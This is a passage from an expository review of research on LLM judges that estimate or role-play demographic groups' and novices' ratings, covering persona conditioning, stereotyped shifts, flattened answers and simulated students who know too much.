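For example, one comment included the phrase "men are trash". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but 89% did.

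Non-binary raters called the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Reasoning generally lowered models' estimates of this figure, so its effect on accuracy depended on the model's original estimate. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated 79%, so lowering the estimate brought it closer to the real figure. Qwen3 32B estimated 61% and GPT-5.4 nano 59%, so reasoning moved them further away. The analysis is preliminary, but it suggests that developers should check a model's reasoning-based estimates against some real ratings before they switch reasoning on.

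Worked examples in the prompt can also make estimates less accurate. Adding three comments with the true percentages for women improved one GPT model's estimates but made GPT-5.1's worse.

### Narrow and rare groups

To study narrower groups, Amin and colleagues used DICES-350, a dataset in which more than 100 people judged the safety of a chatbot's response in each conversation. In one conversation, a parent says he is going to hit his teenage son with a belt, and the chatbot replies that it isn't picking up on his "vibe". The models estimated what percentage of a group, such as college-educated people, would call the reply unsafe.

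All 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Models also generally did worse on less common racial and age groups. For example, they did worse on Black raters than on White raters. This is likely because the training text contains less about these groups, or mostly stereotypes.

Measurements are also less reliable for narrow groups. Only a few of the 100 or so raters belong to such a group, so their average is a noisy estimate of what the group as a whole thinks, and even a perfect estimator would appear to make larger errors. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because several models did better on Gen Z men with at most a high school education than on Gen Z people in general. A narrow group may be easier to predict if its members agree more or write a lot online.

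DICES contains no human estimates, so these results don't show whether people would do better where models get worse. Amin and colleagues expect people to do better than models when a group is small and close-knit and the rater belongs to it.

### A good estimate without knowing the group

A model can estimate a group's reaction accurately while knowing nothing about the group. If 80% of women and 78% of men would call a comment toxic, a model that answers "79%" for everyone will have almost no error. Amin and colleagues therefore also measured whether raters could predict the difference between two groups:

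Δ*(x) = f*(x, g₁) − f*(x, g₂)

They calculated the correlation between the real and estimated differences across the comments. Someone who gives the same answer for every group gets no credit on this test, however accurate that answer is.

For women and men, people estimating for their own gender had a correlation of 0.27. The best model, GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning, reached 0.34, but the difference could be due to chance. People estimating for the other gender did at least as well, at 0.35. Outsiders may therefore misjudge the overall level of ratings but still have a fair sense of which comments the groups rate differently.

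When estimating differences between men and non-binary people, people answering for their own group scored 0.31 and got the direction right 68% of the time. Several models scored significantly lower, between 0.05 and 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human score. Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues attribute this to how closely the two groups agree.

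Even the best of these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the real differences. Some of the rest is noise in the measured group means. If the true share is 60%, the measured share has a standard error of about 13 points with 15 raters and about 7 points with 55. Still, both people and models seem to get most of their accuracy from judging how harsh a comment is, and only a little from taking account of who is reading it. Similarly, Dong and colleagues' judge was usually right on PRISM even without a profile.

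### Toxic comments and helpful answers

Estimating how many people would call a comment toxic is different from estimating how many would find an answer helpful. The comments ranged from harmless to vicious, so a model could make fairly good estimates by recognizing insults. Two competent answers about a leaking tap differ in ways that matter only to some readers, so a judge that doesn't know who the readers are has little basis for estimating how they would rate each answer.

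Women are also the authority on whether a comment offends women. A tenant can say which answer she prefers, but she may not know which one will help until she has tried to follow it. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to other subjects without new tests, and say that models' biases could be larger for political views, aesthetic preferences and cultural values.

The method would carry over easily to ratings of helpfulness. Each first-time tenant could say whether they prefer the longer answer, and researchers could compare the percentage who do with a person's or model's estimate. Asking for a percentage may suit a model better than having it answer as one tenant after another, since Amin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models conveyed a group's opinions more accurately by describing them than by role-playing. To test this on helpfulness, researchers would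 need many members of a group to rate the same pair of answers. They could start with the shared prompts in the Community Alignment dataset, though its raters may never have been in the described user's situation, such as having a leaking tap.

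## Language-model judges told to answer as a member of a group

A researcher can tell an LLM judge that it belongs to a group and ask it for a rating, instead of asking what percentage of the group would object to something. The prompt might be "You are a Black woman. How offensive is this comment?" This is an example of demographic conditioning, and it produces a role-played rating. It adds only a line to the prompt, so it's a cheap substitute for raters a company hasn't recruited, but it works only if it moves the judge's ratings toward those of real group members.

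### Mixed results from 2023 and 2024

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, had 17 models label texts from seven datasets for toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. Adding a demographic description sometimes raised accuracy, by up to eight percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. In extreme cases, the descriptions changed more than 80% of a model's labels, but models that changed more labels didn't become more accurate. Paraphrasing the prompt changed up to 35% of labels.

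Some of the gains can't have come from knowing who the raters were. For five of the seven datasets, Beck and colleagues had no usable demographic data on the raters, so they borrowed descriptions of people who had rated a different dataset. InstructGPT's accuracy on one set of news comments still rose from 76% to 79%. They took a majority vote over five descriptions per text, and voting over several versions of a prompt may raise accuracy regardless of what the descriptions contain.

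In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to rate how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were. They then asked how a member of a particular group would rate them. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness but made no difference for GPT-4. Naming the group made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings of politeness.

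Such results may arise partly because demographics often have little to do with the ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that such attributes explained less than 10% of the variation in people's labels on many tasks. On a set of survey questions where the attributes mattered to varying degrees, the best models explained up to 81% of the variation in people's answers. Where the attributes explained little, adding them to the prompt had little effect.

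A model's ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the group. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude demographic profiles and placebo profiles, which listed a height, star sign, house number and favorite color. The placebos changed ratings substantially, sometimes more than the demographics did, though no placebo attribute had a consistent effect. So a large change in ratings isn't evidence that the judge has taken on a group's perspective. Researchers have to check whether the judge's ratings moved closer to the group's.

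### Scoring a judge against a group's distribution

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran this check on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used three of the five sets of ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues had used for training: the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. After removing groups with too few raters, they had 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts.

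The researchers gave the judge a profile with one or two attributes, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", followed by a text and five possible ratings. They recorded the probability the judge assigned to each rating rather than asking it to write an answer. They then compared these probabilities with the share of real group members who had chosen each rating.

They measured the difference with the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the same quantity as the Wasserstein distance in the election study. If P_k is the share of the judge's probability on ratings up to and including k, and Q_k is the same share for the group, then

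EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

s = 1 − EMD / 4

The largest possible distance is 4, when the judge puts everything at one end of the scale and the whole group is at the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible match.

In one example, a Reddit commenter hopes that a court will strike down some laws and that old politicians will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Llama 70B rated it with and without a profile:

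| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama told it is a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama told it is a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Llama with no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

For the men, the running totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1, and Llama's are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The gaps of 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01 add up to 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. For the women, the gaps of 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25 add up to 1.30, so the score is about 0.67.

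Like the plumbers and the tenants, the two groups had the same mean rating, 2.5, but the men's ratings were in the middle and the women's were split. For the women, Llama put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", perhaps because it predicted that any woman would agree with the comment. Two of the women chose that rating, but one chose "very offensive".

Occhipinti and colleagues measured a profile's effect by subtracting the judge's score without the profile from its score with it. On this comment, Llama without a profile scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, and the profiles improved those scores by about 0.15 and 0.04.

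A judge that gave all five ratings equal probability, without reading the comment, would have scored 0.85 for these women, much better than Llama. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also measured mode accuracy, which is how often the judge's most likely rating was the group's most common one. A judge can't improve its mode accuracy just by spreading its probability out.

### Whose ratings a judge gives by default

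Without a profile, most of the judges matched White annotators best, including all the base models (which have not been trained to follow instructions) and most of the instruction-tuned ones. The average gap between the scores for White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On the five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 equals moving an extra 19% of the judge's probability by one point. Over all three tasks, the judges also matched college-educated people best. They matched men and women about equally well.

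Some of the racial gap comes from differences in the number of raters per text. A group with several raters usually has a wider spread of ratings, so a model's ratings overlap with it more easily than with a single rating. When the researchers kept one random rating per group and text, the gaps shrank. A few of the base models' gaps reversed, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better than Black ones. The direction of the gap is therefore more certain than its size. The closer match with college-educated annotators is less consistent, because on offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less.

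Other studies found a similar default. All nine models that Sun and colleagues tested gave ratings closer to White annotators' average ratings than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Schäfer and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude with individual annotators, which avoids the problem of unequal group sizes. Both models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness. These differences are small on a five-point scale, and the annotators' demographics explained little of their overall disagreement with the models.

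A judge given no persona usually rates slightly more like a White rater than a Black one, so leaving the persona out doesn't make it neutral.

### Closer to some groups, further from others

Adding a profile made little difference to instruction-tuned judges on average, improving five of the 12, making five worse and leaving two unchanged. The average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. The judges' judgments moved closer to those of White people, men, and people whose highest qualification was a college degree or a high school diploma, and further from those of Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles help majority groups and harm minority groups, though people with graduate degrees don't fit that description well.

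The losses were largest on offensiveness. Telling a judge that it was Black lowered its score against Black annotators' ratings by an average of 0.074. The loss was 0.035 for Asian people and for women. The largest loss in the study was 0.087, for Black women (95% interval 0.051 to 0.132), which is equivalent to moving 35% of the judge's probability one point further from the group's ratings on the five-point scale. On intimacy, there was a clear loss only for Black annotators (0.018), and on politeness there was no clear loss for any minority group.

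Suppose a company adds "you are a Black woman" to its judge's prompt because it worries that the judge overlooks what offends Black women. With these models, the judge's ratings would on average match Black women's ratings less well than without that line.

### Measuring a stereotype

A faithful profile would move the judge by as much as the group really differs from everyone else. If Black annotators rate comments 0.05 higher than the average annotator does, telling the judge that it is Black should raise its ratings by about 0.05. A shift that follows an expectation about the group and not the group's own ratings is stereotyping. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the two amounts, using mean ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for instruction-tuned judges:

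| Profile | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: judge's shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: judge's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.016 | −0.011 |

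Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the judges exaggerated the difference by about half. Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else did, but judges told to answer as women rated them as more offensive. Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than average, while the Asian profile raised the judges' politeness ratings. Black annotators were the only group that found the emails more polite, and the judges barely reproduced that difference.

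Exaggeration alone doesn't explain why judges matched Black annotators less well. A judge that started at the overall human average would have been 0.052 too low for Black annotators, and a shift of +0.080 would have brought it closer, to 0.028 too high. So the judges must have started from the wrong baseline or shifted on the wrong comments.

Occhipinti and colleagues' results support the first explanation. The more a profile raised a judge's offensiveness ratings, the further those ratings moved from the group's, with a correlation of −0.93. Instruction-tuned judges mostly gave higher ratings, which took them further from the human ratings, whichever of the more heavily penalized groups the profile named. If a judge already rates the comments as too offensive, a profile that raises its ratings makes them less accurate, even when the group is more sensitive than average.

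On politeness, the same kind of error made the judges look better. Without a profile, they rated the emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated them at 0.58. Most profiles raised the judges' ratings, which brought them closer to those of people in general. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A researcher who looked only at the scores could conclude that conditioning worked, when it had mostly corrected a general tendency to rate emails too low.

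### Base models and the limits of the evidence

Conditioning, by contrast, brought base models closer to every group on average, and it improved 10 of the 11 models. The average gain was only 0.014, but mode accuracy also rose, by 0.032. This suggests the gain was not just an artifact of how the score treats base models' widely spread probabilities.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 of the models, and they conclude that instruction tuning is a possible source of the uneven effects. The comparison is good evidence for this, but it doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. Refusals aren't the cause, because the instruction-tuned models put at least 99.7% of their probability on the five ratings.

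Developers have little reason to go back to base models. Instruction-tuned judges without a profile scored 0.077 higher than base ones, several times what the base models gained from a profile. Larger instruction-tuned models also matched people better, but size was almost unrelated to how much a profile helped.

Each text had only about six human raters, and many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, whose rating can't show how opinions vary within the group. With a single rater, a judge gets the best expected score by putting all its probability on the group's median rating, even if the group is evenly split. For these texts, the study therefore tests whether the judge is close to a typical member, not whether it reproduces the group's distribution of ratings. The average losses are still fairly reliable because the study used many texts, and they remained when the researchers resampled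 the raters.

The study also has no placebo profiles, so some of the change may come from adding any profile at all. But that can't easily explain why the same sentence helped with "White" and hurt with "Black".

Occhipinti and colleagues didn't test closed models, and Schäfer and colleagues tested closed models from 2024, so how conditioning affects the strongest current judges is unknown. None of the texts was an assistant's response, and judges may have fewer or different stereotypes about who likes step-by-step answers.

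### Flattening

A judge can match a group's average answer but vary its answers less than the group's members do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, measured this by collecting free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities, including Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. The questions included what it is like to belong to the group, what people think about immigration and whether a message is toxic. Four models then answered as people with those identities, with 100 answers per identity and question.

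The researchers sorted the answers into five categories based on, for example, how hard an answer made life in America sound. 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only about three categories. People classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models', which could account for some of the difference. But the wording and meaning of all four models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure.

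Models playing non-binary people often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. One real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they", and another about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary. Role-played ratings based on the models' descriptions would represent one common experience many times.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

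Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn from text, which they argue rewards the most likely answer. It is doubtful that this is the full explanation, because a model minimizes the usual training loss by matching the real frequencies of different continuations. Later tuning is probably a large part of the cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly judges spread their probability over five ratings, on a scale from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (equal across all five). Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models averaged 0.27. All four models in the flattening study had been through this kind of tuning.

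Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. On questions about identity and politics, the models' answers often resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers, especially for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers didn't find this problem on their rating tasks, where the differences between groups were small. The result therefore gives more reason for caution about simulated interviews than about ratings, though flattening affected both.

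Demographics may be unnecessary if the aim is only to get varied answers. Personas with everyday details, such as a cat named George and a favorite meal, produced at least as much variety in GPT-4's answers as personas that specified race, gender or age.

### The same persona, introduced differently

Researchers who test only one wording may mistake its effect for the effect of the persona. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their experiment as an interview in which the judge appeared to state its own race or age. This lowered instruction-tuned judges' scores by a further 0.020 on average and made the effect of conditioning negative for all 16 groups. For Black annotators, the loss grew from 0.027 to 0.035. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the original wording, but whether conditioning helps for White people or men depends on which wording is used.

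Wang and colleagues tried using names, telling models "You are Darnell Pierre" instead of asking them to speak as a Black man. For Black men and women, names often brought the answers closer to what group members had written, perhaps because online text comes with its author's name more often than with their race. There were exceptions, and names helped less for White men and women. Names also can't convey some attributes, such as impaired vision.

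*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine common types of persona prompt across 15 demographic groups. Some prompts tell the model to be a person, some ask it to think of one, and others put the persona in an interview. The wording had a large effect on stereotyping and on how well the answers matched human survey responses, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026).

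Weeber and colleagues studied a related case, in which the persona describes the user and the model answers that user's questions. They conveyed age, gender or race in six ways to seven models, and counted how often people of different groups got significantly different answers. They had 24 combinations of a task and an attribute:

| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with significant differences |
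|---|---|
| A name in the system prompt, where developers put general instructions | 1 of 24 |
| A real person's earlier conversation | 9 of 24 |
| An explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The direction of the difference could change too. When the models decided whether someone who had described a quarrel online was in the wrong, earlier conversations tended to lower their accuracy for White users and raise it for Black users, while explicit statements of race did the opposite. The models were answering users, not judging on a group's behalf, so the counts don't carry over to LLM judges. But the study is a good reason to test several wordings before claiming that a judge does or doesn't respond to a persona. An explicit label is the easiest to test, but it may exaggerate how much a model would react to a real user.

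### Why models can still estimate group averages well

Some judges told to answer as women move further from women's own ratings. This seems to conflict with the results of Amin and colleagues, whose models estimated women's reactions about as well as labels from a few women did.

Part of the explanation is that the models had different tasks. Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Occhipinti and colleagues asked the judge to answer as one person and treated its probabilities as the distribution for the group. In theory, both methods could give the same result. If 60% of women would choose a rating, a perfect predictor given only the fact that the rater is a woman should assign that rating a probability of 60%. But an instruction-tuned model tends to put nearly all its probability on one or two ratings, so it may do badly when answering as one person even if it contains the information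 needed for a good estimate.

The difference in tasks probably doesn't fully explain the results. Sun and colleagues asked how offensive "a White person" would find a comment, without telling the model to be that person, and compared its answer with the group's average. Naming the group didn't reliably bring the two closer. But their prompt asked for a single whole-number rating, so the task was closer to describing one member than to estimating an average.

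A model can also estimate a group's average rating well while ignoring the group. Black annotators rated the Reddit comments 0.052 higher than average on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.21 points on the five-point scale. A judge that predicted the overall average for every comment, regardless of race, would therefore be about 0.21 points too low for Black annotators on average. This would add only about 0.04 to its squared error, whereas the ratings have a variance of about 0.58, based on the standard deviation of 0.76 points that Sun and colleagues report. The judge would look accurate for Black annotators, although its error would be larger if their disagreement with others varied a lot from comment to comment.

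In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.85 between models' and people's ratings of offensiveness, depending on the dataset and model. Even a correlation of 0.85 is weak evidence that a model can reproduce a particular group's judgments, and Amin and colleagues' models did much worse at predicting differences between groups.

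The two sets of results are compatible, but they come from different models, texts and scores, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from role-playing. To find out, researchers could give the same models the same comments, ask them once to answer as a group member and once to estimate the group's ratings, and compare both sets of answers with real members' ratings. They would need enough members to measure how the group differs from everyone else.

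## Rating for a novice, an expert or a user at risk

A persona can also describe how much someone knows, such as "a first-time tenant who has never held a wrench" or "a plumber with 20 years in the trade". Knowledge is harder to role-play than taste. A rater who likes short answers can still choose the longer answer for someone who likes long ones. But a rater who knows what a washer is won't be confused by "swap the washer", so they have to guess whether the tenant would be.

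Playing an expert is hard for the opposite reason, because the rater may lack the expert's knowledge. Suppose an answer tells the user to replace the washer in a tap that uses a ceramic cartridge. A plumber would notice that the tap has no washer. A rater playing a plumber would probably miss this, however well they imitate a plumber's impatience with long answers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against identifying experts only by how they reason, since an astrologer can reason consistently about the stars and still make inaccurate predictions. A rater playing an expert can likewise use the right vocabulary while approving a wrong answer.

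### Experts who predict how beginners will do

Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In a second study, Hinds manipulated participants' expertise instead of comparing people who already differed. In both studies, people with more expertise predicted less accurately. They underestimated how long novices would need, and techniques designed to correct this helped little. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate expertise may predict better, perhaps because they know the task but still remember finding it difficult.

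People's own knowledge also consistently biases their estimates of whether others know simple facts. In the four experiments of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Other researchers have found that explicitly warning people about the bias doesn't reduce it.

Economists have modeled this bias as a weighted average:

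estimate = w × (what the rater knows) + (1 − w) × (what the novice knows)

If w is 0, the rater sets their own knowledge aside completely, and if w is 1, they assume that everyone knows what they know. Suppose every plumber can find the valve that shuts off the water, but only 30% of first-time tenants can. A plumber with a w of 0.4 would estimate that 58% of tenants can find it (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30). He might then approve an answer that begins "isolate the supply" because he thinks most tenants can follow it, when 70% would be stuck at the first step.

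A company that hires experts to check whether answers are correct therefore shouldn't assume that they can also judge whether a beginner will understand them. Someone who fixed their first tap last month may be a better judge of this. Hinds measured predictions of time, not ratings of answers, so this would need its own test, though an inexpensive one.

### Ten students play five levels of expertise

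Researchers often ask knowledgeable people to play beginners. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, did this to test PASSING, an assistant that asks about a user's understanding before it answers. In one example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can show fainter objects. PASSING asks whether the user knows how gathering light differs from magnification, and the user replies that they thought a bigger aperture was mainly about zooming in. After one more question, PASSING classifies the user as an advanced beginner and explains that doubling the aperture roughly quadruples the light gathered.

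Cao and Huang recruited ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence. Each student played users at five levels (novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert) and held ten conversations at each level, for a total of 50. The students received a description of how people at each level think, example responses, and a list of concepts that a person at that level should know. After each conversation, they used five-point scales to rate the answer's factual accuracy, how understandable it was for the user they were playing, and their satisfaction.

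The students compared PASSING with IDL, a method that infers expertise from a user's earlier conversations. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 academic disciplines, and from school science exams. This table shows the students' satisfaction ratings. It also shows how much more accurate PASSING's answers seemed than IDL's, both to the students and to an LLM judge that rated separate conversations with simulated users:

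| Model and questions | Satisfaction with PASSING | Satisfaction with IDL | Accuracy gap, students | Accuracy gap, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 4.56 | 3.37 | +0.61 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, school science | 4.58 | 3.55 | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 4.43 | 3.31 | +1.02 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, school science | 4.58 | 3.31 | +0.69 | +0.01 |

The students clearly preferred PASSING. Cao and Huang report the lowest p-values their test can give with ten people, so every student must have given PASSING a higher average satisfaction score in all four settings.

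The students rated PASSING's answers as much more accurate than IDL's, even though they had a reference answer to check against and instructions to ignore how well the response suited the user's level. The LLM judge's accuracy ratings were almost the same for both, or slightly higher for IDL. The two sets of conversations weren't the same, which may explain part of this disagreement. But the students could tell which assistant asked questions first, and people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it more highly. If that affected their accuracy ratings, it probably affected their satisfaction ratings too.

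PASSING identified the level that a student was playing in 56% to 77% of conversations, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the students' guide described each level using the same five aspects as the form that PASSING fills in, including what the person knows, how they filter information and how invested they feel in the outcome. The students were therefore acting out the signs that PASSING uses to identify the level. A real novice may not show these signs, and may confidently use a technical term they have misunderstood.

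The students' ratings had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 with one another and 0.79 with an LLM judge's ratings of the same conversations. As with PERSONA's crowdworkers, this doesn't show that the people the students were playing would agree with their ratings.

The study provides some evidence about suitability, though its conclusions are more reliable as a comparison of two assistants than as a measure of how satisfied novices are. Without any acting, a student can check an answer against the list of concepts and notice that it uses "aperture" without explaining it. But a student who already understands telescopes can't tell whether the explanation would have taught them anything. The students had the opposite problem when they played experts in subjects such as law or chemistry, where they probably knew too little to notice what an expert would object to.

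Cao and Huang could have got first-person ratings from the same ten computing students, who are real novices in some of MMLU-Pro's disciplines. The students could have stated their level for each question, read the answer, and then tried to solve a related problem. Their success would have shown whether the answer helped them, regardless of how satisfied they were.

### The levels of expertise in real conversations

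Cao and Huang had students play each level equally often, but real users aren't spread evenly across levels. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, analyzed 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's expertise from their side of the conversation, on a similar five-point scale. It labeled 63.9% of users as novices, 5.2% as proficient and 1.6% as experts.

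If those proportions are right, an average that weights the five levels equally gives experts more than 12 times their real weight and novices less than a third of theirs. An assistant that pleases experts and confuses novices could get a good average score while failing most of its users. Researchers can correct this by reporting results for each level and weighting them by that level's share of the assistant's own traffic. Copilot's proportions aren't universal, because Palta and colleagues left out topics to which expertise seemed irrelevant, such as travel, and sampled the rest by topic.

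GPT-4-Turbo also rated the expertise of Copilot's responses and labeled 77% of them proficient or expert. Users seemed more satisfied with these responses, whatever their own level of expertise. They were less satisfied when Copilot's expertise fell below their own, especially on complex tasks. Users wrote more when Copilot responded at a level similar to their own.

These results complicate Cao and Huang's description of novices as needing short answers without jargon. A rater who has that description in mind may mark down an expert answer that a real novice would have liked. But "expert" in Palta and colleagues' study refers to the knowledge an answer shows, and a knowledgeable answer can still use plain words. A novice can also be satisfied with an answer without understanding it. A confident explanation of valve seats may impress the tenant and still leave her unable to fix her tap.

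Users in the study did not report their expertise or satisfaction. GPT-4 estimated both, although people had checked samples of its labels. The results are only correlations, and mismatched expertise explained only about 11% of the variation in estimated satisfaction in the main analysis. Expertise is also hard to infer from text. When Cao and Huang gave GPT-4o single school science questions and asked about the user's level, it answered "unknown" 83% of the time. Palta and colleagues used only conversations with at least two turns on each side, which gave GPT-4 more evidence, but a chemist who types short, casual messages might still look like a novice.

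### Judging as a teacher and judging as a learner

*ELI-Why* (2025) is a collection of "why" questions for testing whether language models can explain things to people with different educational backgrounds. It includes both third-person and first-person ratings of explanations. In one study, raters acted as educators and judged whether an explanation suited elementary school, high school or graduate school. GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations that non-specialists put together.

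In the other study, raters judged, as learners, whether an explanation met their own needs. On average, they rated GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suitable than the ones people had put together. GPT-4 did especially badly at informing advanced learners.

Educators and learners both preferred the human explanations on average, so a developer would have reached the same overall conclusion from either group. This is encouraging for third-person ratings, but it doesn't show that an educator can predict whether a learner will find a particular explanation useful. A graduate student may learn nothing from a graduate-level explanation in her own field because she already knows the material, and may want a high-school explanation in another field. To test whether educators can predict what learners find useful, researchers would need both groups to rate the same explanations and then compare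 the ratings for each one.

Automated measures also lend some support to the educators' verdict. In several model families, explanations written for different grades often had similar complexity. GPT-4 is an old model, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to current assistants. The two kinds of rating would still be worth comparing on newer models.

### When a simulated student knows too much

Language models have a more extreme version of the expert's problem. Developers train them to give correct answers, and a prompt such as "you are a weak student" doesn't remove what they have learned. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this competence leakage, meaning that a simulated student shows knowledge the real student lacks.

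They measured it by having a model, Qwen3.5-397B, answer questions that real students had already answered. One set came from the science section of ENEM, Brazil's national exam for secondary schools, and another from third-grade mathematics in China. They divided the real students into thirds by accuracy and compared each third with its simulated counterparts:

| Percentage answered correctly | ENEM: weakest third | Middle | Strongest | Mathematics: weakest third | Middle | Strongest |
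|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22 | 39 | 61 | 74 | 85 | 93 |
| Model told to answer as a student | 83 | 83 | 83 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with the student's history and profile | 78 | 80 | 82 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| HACHIMI-II | 15 | 39 | 68 | 74 | 84 | 92 |

On ENEM, the weakest real students got about one question in five right, while the model playing them got about four in five. The model could hardly have told students apart without any information about them, but giving it their histories and profiles made little difference.

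In mathematics, by contrast, the role-played students did much worse than the real ones, so the problem can't be only that the model knows too much. Jiang and colleagues treat both cases as leakage because the model and prompt, rather than the student, set the level of ability. The mathematics result is closer to a stereotype of third-graders, applied equally to children who get 74% and 93% of their answers right.

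The simulated students also rarely made real students' mistakes. Jiang and colleagues examined the turns in mathematics tutoring transcripts where the real student made an error. Role-playing models produced no error in 82% to 93% of these turns. For example, one student expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, while all four role-playing methods gave the correct answer, 3n − 12.

An LLM judge playing a novice may have the same problem. If it can follow "isolate the supply", it may judge that the tenant can too. It may also overcorrect and reject every answer that contains a technical word. Neither error would be obvious from its written reasons, since a model can write "as a beginner, I find this confusing" whether or not a beginner would be confused. Jiang and colleagues studied answers to exercises and tutors' questions, not ratings of explanations, so how often LLM judges make these errors is unknown.

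### Models that won't say "don't know"

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) also reports this problem. Its system helps people without technical knowledge specify a website by answering multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether a "slow" page is one whose main content takes too long to appear or one with a long time to first byte, the delay before the server starts to respond. Users can answer "DontKnow" if a question is beyond them or "DontCare" if it doesn't matter to them.

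Zhou and colleagues wanted a language model to play these users, but they report that Claude and GPT-5 couldn't act as a non-expert who gives either of those answers. This is a brief remark in an appendix, which gives no figures and doesn't specify the version of Claude, and a different prompt might have worked. But the problem is serious for anyone who tests an assistant on simulated users. If the simulated users always choose an option, a developer may conclude that people understand the questions when many real users wouldn't.

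The researchers used DeepSeek R1 instead and compared it with human annotators on 272 samples. The annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time, and R1 matched their agreed answers 67.7% of the time. A smaller model the researchers trained for the role reached 70.7%. These scores are close to human agreement, but the annotators were also playing a user, based on a document describing the website that user wanted. The scores also combine all the answers, so they don't show whether R1 outputs "DontKnow" at the right times.

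### Predicting the mistake

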